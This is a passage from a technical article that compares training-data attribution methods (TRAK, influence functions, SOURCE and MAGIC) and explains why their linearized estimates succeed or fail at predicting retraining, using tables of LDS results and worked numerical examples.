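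Tong and colleagues find that k should be much larger than d/B² to keep the groups apart. With the complete scores averaged over M independently trained and projected models, only Mk has to be that large. TRAK instead averages the error factors 1 − pᵢ and the similarities separately, then multiplies the two averages. If two models have error factors of 0.1 and 0.3 and similarities of 2 and 4, the average of their products is 0.7, but the product of their averages is 0.6. This difference does not generally vanish as M grows, though it doesn't change the order of magnitude of the scores in either group.

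### A check on CIFAR-10

Tong and colleagues also tested the approximations on CIFAR-10 photographs, using logistic regression instead of a neural network. They reduced each image to 200 random combinations of its pixels and fitted a ten-label model with 1,800 weights, which classified 38.7% of the test images correctly. They then computed the influence of 100 training images on 100 test images.

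The table shows the average overlap, across test images, between the training images with the highest estimated influence and those with the highest true influence. Since there were only 100 training images to choose from, random lists would overlap by the amounts in the last row.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized influence | 74.0% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Projected, k = 1,350 | 68.0% | 57.6% | 67.4% |
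| Projected, k = 900 | 44.0% | 47.3% | 62.8% |
| Projected, k = 450 | 26.0% | 34.3% | 58.6% |
| Random choice | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Linearization found the most influential image for 74 of the 100 test images, but it put the top five in exactly the right order for only six. This fits the theory, in which linearization preserves large differences in influence but may not preserve small ones. Chance alone gives 50% on the top-50 measure, so the projected scores' figures there are much less impressive than they look.

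The class scores in this model are linear in the weights, so all the linearization error comes from converting the scores into log-odds. The model learns no features, and its training loss is convex. The check supports the theory on realistic data but does not measure the error that changing features would cause in a deep network.

### Where the theorem applies

The main theorems cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, so they don't apply to most modern networks. They also assume that the training loss has similar curvature in every direction, up to a constant factor. Without weight decay, a network with more weights than examples can't meet this condition, because the surrogate's loss is flat in some directions.

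More data would not help an ordinary ReLU network meet the condition. If we double a hidden unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, the network's output stays the same on every input. At any minimum of the unpenalized loss, the curvature along such rescalings is therefore zero, however many examples there are.

Another assumption is that ℓ″ stays above some positive constant. For the logistic loss, this excludes very confident predictions, because ℓ″ is only about 0.001 when the correct label has probability 0.999. Many image classifiers reach this level of confidence on most of their training images.

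The theorem also defines retraining as finding the exact minimum of the loss without one example, so it doesn't account for early stopping or random differences between training runs.

### A decomposition with a small linearization error

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about linearization. They study *influence functions*, the standard inverse-Hessian estimates that Zhang and Zhang also examined. They split the gap between these estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts by changing the retraining procedure one step at a time.

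The table shows the parts for networks with two hidden layers, trained on two small regression data sets, Concrete and Energy. Each number is the average distance between the outputs before and after the change. These estimates used the full Hessian.

| Part | Change to the procedure | Concrete | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the final weights, not the initial ones | 0.079 | 0.016 |
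| Proximity gap | A penalty discourages moving away from the final weights | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Non-convergence gap | The network's own outputs replace the training targets | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| Linearization error | A linear approximation replaces the network, and a quadratic one replaces the loss | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact solution | 0.017 | 0.000 |

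Bae and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, an autoencoder and a small language model. For most networks, the linearization and solver errors were at most a tenth the size of the other parts. The linearization error fell as the networks got wider and rose sharply as more examples were removed at once.

This result is compatible with the one from Tong and colleagues because the two papers define linearization error differently. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes this part of the decomposition as the error from ignoring the possible effects of curvature. This error doesn't include the missing second sum, although the description could suggest that it does. When the network's own outputs replace the targets, every ℓ′ becomes zero at the final weights, so the second sum disappears before the linearization step. Its effect counts towards the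 non-convergence gap, even if training has fully converged.

The example with N copies shows this when N = 100 and there is no penalty. Removing one example with target 2 and retraining lowers θ by 0.001672. If the model's own outputs first replace the targets, θ falls by 0.002009. Linearizing that problem gives 0.002000. In this decomposition, the non-convergence gap is 0.000337, even though θ = 1 was the exact minimum, and the linearization error is only 0.000009. In a real network, the non-convergence gap also includes the effect of training for longer, so its size doesn't show how much of it comes from the missing curvature.

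Bae and colleagues then compared estimated changes in test loss with the changes after three kinds of retraining, using a tenth of MNIST. The numbers are Pearson correlations, and the last column is for retraining with both the penalty and the replaced targets.

| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the final weights | Retrained with penalty and replaced targets |
|---|---|---|---|
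| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates closely tracked the effect of removing an example when retraining kept the network's outputs close to their existing values. They were almost useless for predicting the effect of ordinary retraining, even when it used the same initial weights and data order as the original training. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one that leave-one-out retraining measures.

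## How well does the surrogate predict retraining, and what does it miss?

TRAK predicts the effect of retraining much better than earlier methods that need only a few trained networks, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Park and colleagues measured this with the LDS, using networks trained on random halves of the data. They tested image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-2 (only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10) and ImageNet, as well as BERT fine-tuned on QNLI.

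The table compares TRAK with two other methods. *TracIn* sums the inner products of two examples' loss gradients at several points in training and doesn't use an inverse matrix. A *datamodel* is a linear regression with one coefficient per training example, fitted to the outputs of thousands of networks trained on random subsets of the training data.

| Task | TRAK's networks | TRAK | TracIn | Datamodel's networks | Datamodel |
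|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 1,000 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 | 0.056 | 5,000 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 | 0.077 | 20,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.188 | 0.008 | 30,000 | 0.145 |

Datamodels can overtake TRAK when they are fitted to more networks. Two methods can have similar LDS values and still disagree about individual examples. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's scores from 100 networks had an average rank correlation of only 0.26 with the datamodel's coefficients, among training examples with nonzero coefficients. The coefficients are also estimates, so errors in TRAK's scores don't account for all of this disagreement.

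TRAK can find training examples with large effects, which fits Tong and colleagues' finding that strong and weak influences remain distinguishable. For each of 50 facts that mT5-small had learned in fine-tuning, Park and colleagues removed the 500 training texts that TRAK scored highest, about 1% of the training set in total. When they fine-tuned the model on the rest, its accuracy on those facts fell by 34 percentage points. It fell by only 10 points when they removed a similar number of texts chosen by a standard text-search method, and by 12 points when they removed the smaller set of texts labelled as stating the facts.

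### Full gradients and last-layer features

The most direct evidence for TRAK's choice of features comes from an experiment that replaces the full gradients with the last hidden layer's activations, which is equivalent to using only the last layer's gradients. Each score in this table uses 100 networks.

| Task | LDS with full gradients | LDS with last-layer features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.516 | 0.198 |
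| CIFAR-10 | 0.413 | 0.120 |
| QNLI | 0.589 | 0.195 |

A two-label network's logit is exactly linear in its last-layer weights, so the last-layer version has no linearization error as long as the earlier layers stay fixed. This version predicts retraining poorly because retraining also changes the earlier layers. The full gradients include a first-order estimate of those changes, and the higher scores suggest this estimate is informative. Long's support vector machines were usually about as accurate with last-layer features as with the after kernel, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed most of this difference.

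CIFAR-2 and QNLI both have two labels, and the LDS is higher for QNLI, where the network was fine-tuned. This is only weak evidence that the surrogate works better for fine-tuning, because the tasks differ in several other ways. CIFAR-2 uses a small convolutional network and 10,000 images, while QNLI uses BERT, a large language model, and 50,000 pairs of sentences. Park and colleagues also removed a non-linearity before BERT's output layer because it made the outputs level off and so lowered the LDS. Every fine-tuning run also starts from the same pretrained weights, so the retrained networks probably differ less by chance.

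### How noise limits the score

Even perfect attribution scores would not give an LDS of 1, because no score based on the subset can predict the random noise in the retrained outputs.

Suppose that, for a single network, this noise causes four times as much variance as the choice of subset. Averaging the outputs of several networks for each subset reduces the noise. The table gives the correlation between the averaged outputs and the noise-free ones, which is the highest correlation any attribution method could reach.

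| Networks per subset | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

A method whose predictions correlated at 0.8 with the noise-free outputs would score about 0.60 with five networks per subset, the number Park and colleagues used. The real noise level differs between tasks, so LDS values from different tasks or papers aren't directly comparable. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained between 5 and 100 networks per subset, depending on the task, and found that the LDS of several methods rose with more networks per subset.

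Noise matters most when only one example is removed. If 50,000 examples have independent effects of similar size, choosing a random half changes the output by about 112 times as much as removing one example, while the noise stays about the same. Bae and colleagues found that every method's LDS dropped sharply when each subset left out a single example. A linear approximation should be most accurate for such a small change, so the drop is better evidence of noise than of a poor approximation.

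### Linear in the weights, linear in the data

The LDS also assumes that each example contributes a fixed amount to the output, regardless of which other examples are in the subset. A model can have this linearity in the data without being linear in its weights, and vice versa.

The effects of removing training images can fail to add up even when a model is exactly linear in its weights. Suppose such a model starts with all weights at zero and trains until it fits its data exactly. Two of the training images are identical, have a target of 1, and share no features with any other training image. On a third copy of the image, the trained model outputs 1 if at least one of the two was in the training set, and 0 otherwise. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If the model is retrained on random halves of a large training set, the best possible additive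 scores predict its output on the third copy with a rank correlation of only 0.82, even without noise.

The true leave-one-out influences are both zero here, so they would predict nothing about the subsets. Park and colleagues deal with duplicates by training each of TRAK's networks on a random half of the data. About half of the networks trained on one of these images would be trained without the other, and in those networks the included image has an influence of 1.

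Suppose instead that a model outputs θ³ on every input and has training targets 1, 8 and 27. With squared error, training on any two examples makes the output equal the average of their targets, so each example contributes a fixed amount to the output for subsets of equal size. The surrogate's linear output can also reach any average, so it predicts all of these outputs correctly and its LDS is 1. Yet the tangent feature, 3θ², is 8.2 after training on the two smaller targets and 20.2 after training on the two larger ones. The LDS can therefore be perfect even when the tangent features change a lot.

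Real networks lie in between. Park and colleagues chose the log-odds as TRAK's output partly because earlier work had found that additive predictions approximate it well. They point out that a poor choice of output would limit the LDS of every attribution method, however good its attribution scores.

### What happens when TRAK follows its derivation more closely

TRAK's score leaves out parts of the logistic regression formula. Park and colleagues restored or removed these parts one at a time on CIFAR-2, projecting the gradients to 2,000 dimensions.

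| Version of the score | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK's simplified score | 0.499 |
| Denominator restored | 0.499 |
| Factors pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) restored in the matrix | 0.403 |
| Denominator and factors both restored | 0.430 |
| Complete scores averaged across networks | 0.416 |
| Error factor 1 − pᵢ removed | 0.391 |
| Inverse matrix removed | 0.056 |

Apart from a constant, the scores in the last row are the terms of the exact kernel formula for networks trained with weight decay. They are almost useless for predicting retraining here, so most of TRAK's predictive power depends on the inverse matrix.

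It is harder to explain why TRAK does better without the factors pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The curvature of the logistic loss requires them, so they should help if the network behaves like the logistic regression in TRAK's derivation. But restoring them lowered the LDS by about a fifth. Averaging the complete scores from several networks, the more literal way to combine their estimates, also lowered the LDS.

These factors change how much the model's confidence affects the scores. Suppose m identical training images are the only ones with a gradient in a certain direction, and the gradient has length 1. With the factors, each image's score on another copy is 1/(mp), ignoring the denominator. Without them, it is (1 − p)/m. An image with p = 0.99 then scores 61% as much as one with p = 0.6 with the factors, but only 2.5% as much without them. The full formula gives confident examples more influence because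 the loss is nearly flat where the model is confident, so a small push on the weights can move the logit a long way.

The lower LDS might mean that real networks don't respond to retraining in this way, but it could also come from the calculation. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 training images have p = 0.999 and the other 1,000 have p = 0.7. The factors p(1 − p) then add up to about 9 for the confident images and 210 for the rest. A 2,000-dimensional matrix would depend almost entirely on those 1,000 images, making its inverse unstable. The formula also describes removing one example, whereas the LDS tests removing half of them.

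The experiment therefore supports TRAK's combination of tangent features with an inverse matrix, but gives little support for taking the surrogate literally. A least-squares regression on the gradients, with residuals 1 − pᵢ, would give the simplified score just as directly as the logistic regression does.

### One kernel or many

TRAK depends heavily on using several networks. On CIFAR-2, its LDS was 0.096 with one network and 0.516 with 100. If each network's scores were a shared signal plus independent noise, these values would imply that the LDS levels off at about 0.61 as more networks are added. The remaining gap to 1 would have to come from errors that the networks share, noise in the retrained outputs, or effects of training examples that aren't additive. This estimate is rough because different networks' errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

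The networks do not all have to come from separate training runs. On CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.355 with 100 sets of weights from 100 runs, and 0.329 with 100 sets taken at different epochs of five runs.

Park and colleagues also averaged the networks' kernels and computed one set of scores from the result. This gave an LDS of 0.120 on CIFAR-2, compared with 0.499 when they computed scores from each kernel and averaged the scores. They take this to mean that an ensemble of kernel predictors approximates the network better than a predictor with a single kernel.

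However, the averaged kernel's low score may reflect a loss of regularization. Averaging kernels is equivalent to concatenating their features and rescaling them. With 2,000 features per network, five networks produce as many features as CIFAR-2 has training images, and the inverse matrix then has no penalty to stabilize it. In separate tests, Park and colleagues found that the LDS fell when they projected the gradients to too many dimensions, and suggested that a smaller projection acts as a form of regularization. A fair comparison would add a suitable penalty to the averaged kernel.

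### The early stage of training

In an appendix, Park and colleagues suggest that TRAK may describe only the later part of training. They cite earlier work in which a network's features change quickly at first, then stay roughly fixed while training proceeds much as it would for a convex problem. The final kernel would model this later stage. They do not determine how much of TRAK's remaining error comes from the early stage.

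Treating a network's features as fixed is a plausible source of error, because removing half of the data can change which features the network forms as well as how it uses them. Averaging over networks trained on different halves includes a wider range of features but doesn't solve the problem, because each network's estimate still treats that network's features as fixed.

TRAK's low LDS on CIFAR-10 with gradients from barely trained networks is consistent with the idea. The LDS roughly doubled between the first epoch and the fifth, when it reached 0.204, so gradients from the period when the kernel changes fastest are much less useful to TRAK than later ones. But this doesn't show what TRAK misses by ignoring the early stage, which would require a comparison with a method that includes that stage.

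### Following the whole training run

*Unrolled differentiation* treats training as one long calculation and works out how the final weights would change if an example counted slightly less. Counting the example less at one step changes the weights slightly, and each later step multiplies that change by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss at that step. Adding up the resulting changes from all steps gives the total effect. Unlike TRAK's formula, this method doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. The exact calculation requires storing the weights from every step, and Bae and colleagues knew of none for a network with more than 300,000 weights.

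Their method, SOURCE, is cheaper because it divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature are constant within each. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes, it also treats the gradients and curvatures within each segment as statistically independent. In a direction with curvature σ, an influence function multiplies the example's gradient by 1/σ. For a segment of K steps, SOURCE instead multiplies it by

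(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the influence function's factor and SOURCE's are both about 0.1 when σ is 10. When σ is 0.001, the influence function's factor is 1,000 and SOURCE's is about 10, because 100 steps are too few to move far in such a flat direction. SOURCE also multiplies each segment's effect by exp(−ηKσ) for every later segment, so early changes fade in steep directions but persist in flat ones.

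The earlier example of stopping training early shows the difference. The model's output there is a single weight θ, which moves from 0 towards 2. Suppose the training set now contains 100 examples with each of the targets 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the influence, in thousandths, of one example with target 3 when training stops at different points.

| Distance to the minimum still left | True influence | Formula at the final weight | SOURCE, one segment | SOURCE, three segments |
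|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 2.35 | 8.30 | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| 37% | 4.57 | 5.81 | 4.77 | 4.58 |
| 5% | 4.18 | 3.68 | 5.17 | 4.25 |

When training stops early, the formula at the final weight gives a value more than three times too large. SOURCE with one segment has the largest error in the last row, because the example's gradient changes a lot over a longer run. Using three segments nearly removes this error. The model is exactly linear in its weight and learns no features, so SOURCE can beat a final-weight method for reasons unrelated to feature learning.

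### What SOURCE adds in practice

Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TRAK, TracIn and influence functions on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks. They did not include TRAK in the language-modelling comparison. They used six sets of weights from each training run, divided into three segments. When every method used a single training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task, both for networks trained from scratch and for fine-tuned language models such as BERT.

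With ten training runs, all the methods that use an inverse matrix improved greatly, and SOURCE was best on every task except CIFAR-10, where TRAK did better. This exception is important because the CIFAR-10 network was trained from scratch, so the early stage of training should matter most there. TRAK may have had an advantage because its ten networks were trained on random halves of the data, like the subsets in this test, while the other methods used networks trained on all of it. SOURCE did better than the other methods on CIFAR-10 when Bae and colleagues instead removed the highest-scoring examples and checked whether the retrained network misclassified the test image.

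Influence functions are a better comparison than TRAK for judging the value of earlier weights, because in these experiments they used the same curvature approximation as SOURCE. But SOURCE also averaged over six sets of weights, which can reduce noise, and its formula limits the effect of flat directions, which the influence functions barely did. SOURCE usually had a higher LDS with three segments than with one, which is more specific evidence that changes during training matter.

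SOURCE's advantage was clearest in settings where final-weight methods are least justified. Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on data with some incorrect targets or labels. They also trained networks on one dataset and then another, and estimated how examples from the first affected the final outputs. For example, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then on art paintings. TRAK and influence functions cannot separate the two stages, so they combined the datasets for these methods. In these settings, SOURCE using one training run typically outperformed the other methods using ten.

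These results support part of the two-stage conjecture but are not evidence against linearization. SOURCE still predicts the change in the test output from the gradient at the final weights. Its curvature approximation also linearizes the network at each set of weights it uses, so it omits the same second-derivative term as TRAK's surrogate. SOURCE's advantage must come from something else, such as using earlier gradients or accounting for the length of training.

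### An almost exact derivative

*MAGIC* (2025) comes closer to separating the limits of additive prediction from the errors of a particular method. It multiplies each training example's loss by a weight, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is removed. It then differentiates through the training process to find how the trained network's output changes with these weights when they all equal 1, and uses this derivative to predict the output for other weights. The prediction is linear in the example weights, but it doesn't require the network to be linear in its own parameters or its tangent features to stay fixed.

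When 1% of the training data was removed, *MAGIC*'s predictions had an LDS close to 1 and almost exactly matched the actual test losses. The methods it was compared with often scored below 0.4. Noise in the retrained outputs and non-additive effects can't explain that gap, because both would have limited *MAGIC* too. The other methods' estimates of the training examples' influence must have been inaccurate. The gap doesn't show how much of the error came from linearizing around the final weights, because methods that do this also make approximations about curvature and convergence.

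*MAGIC*'s LDS fell when 20% of the data was removed. The paper attributes this to curvature in how the output depends on the example weights, which a derivative at the full training set can't capture. TRAK's usual test removes 50%, so even an exact derivative at the full training set might score well below 1 on it. TRAK partly avoids this problem because it computes its estimates from networks trained on random halves of the data, which are the same size as the training sets used in the test.
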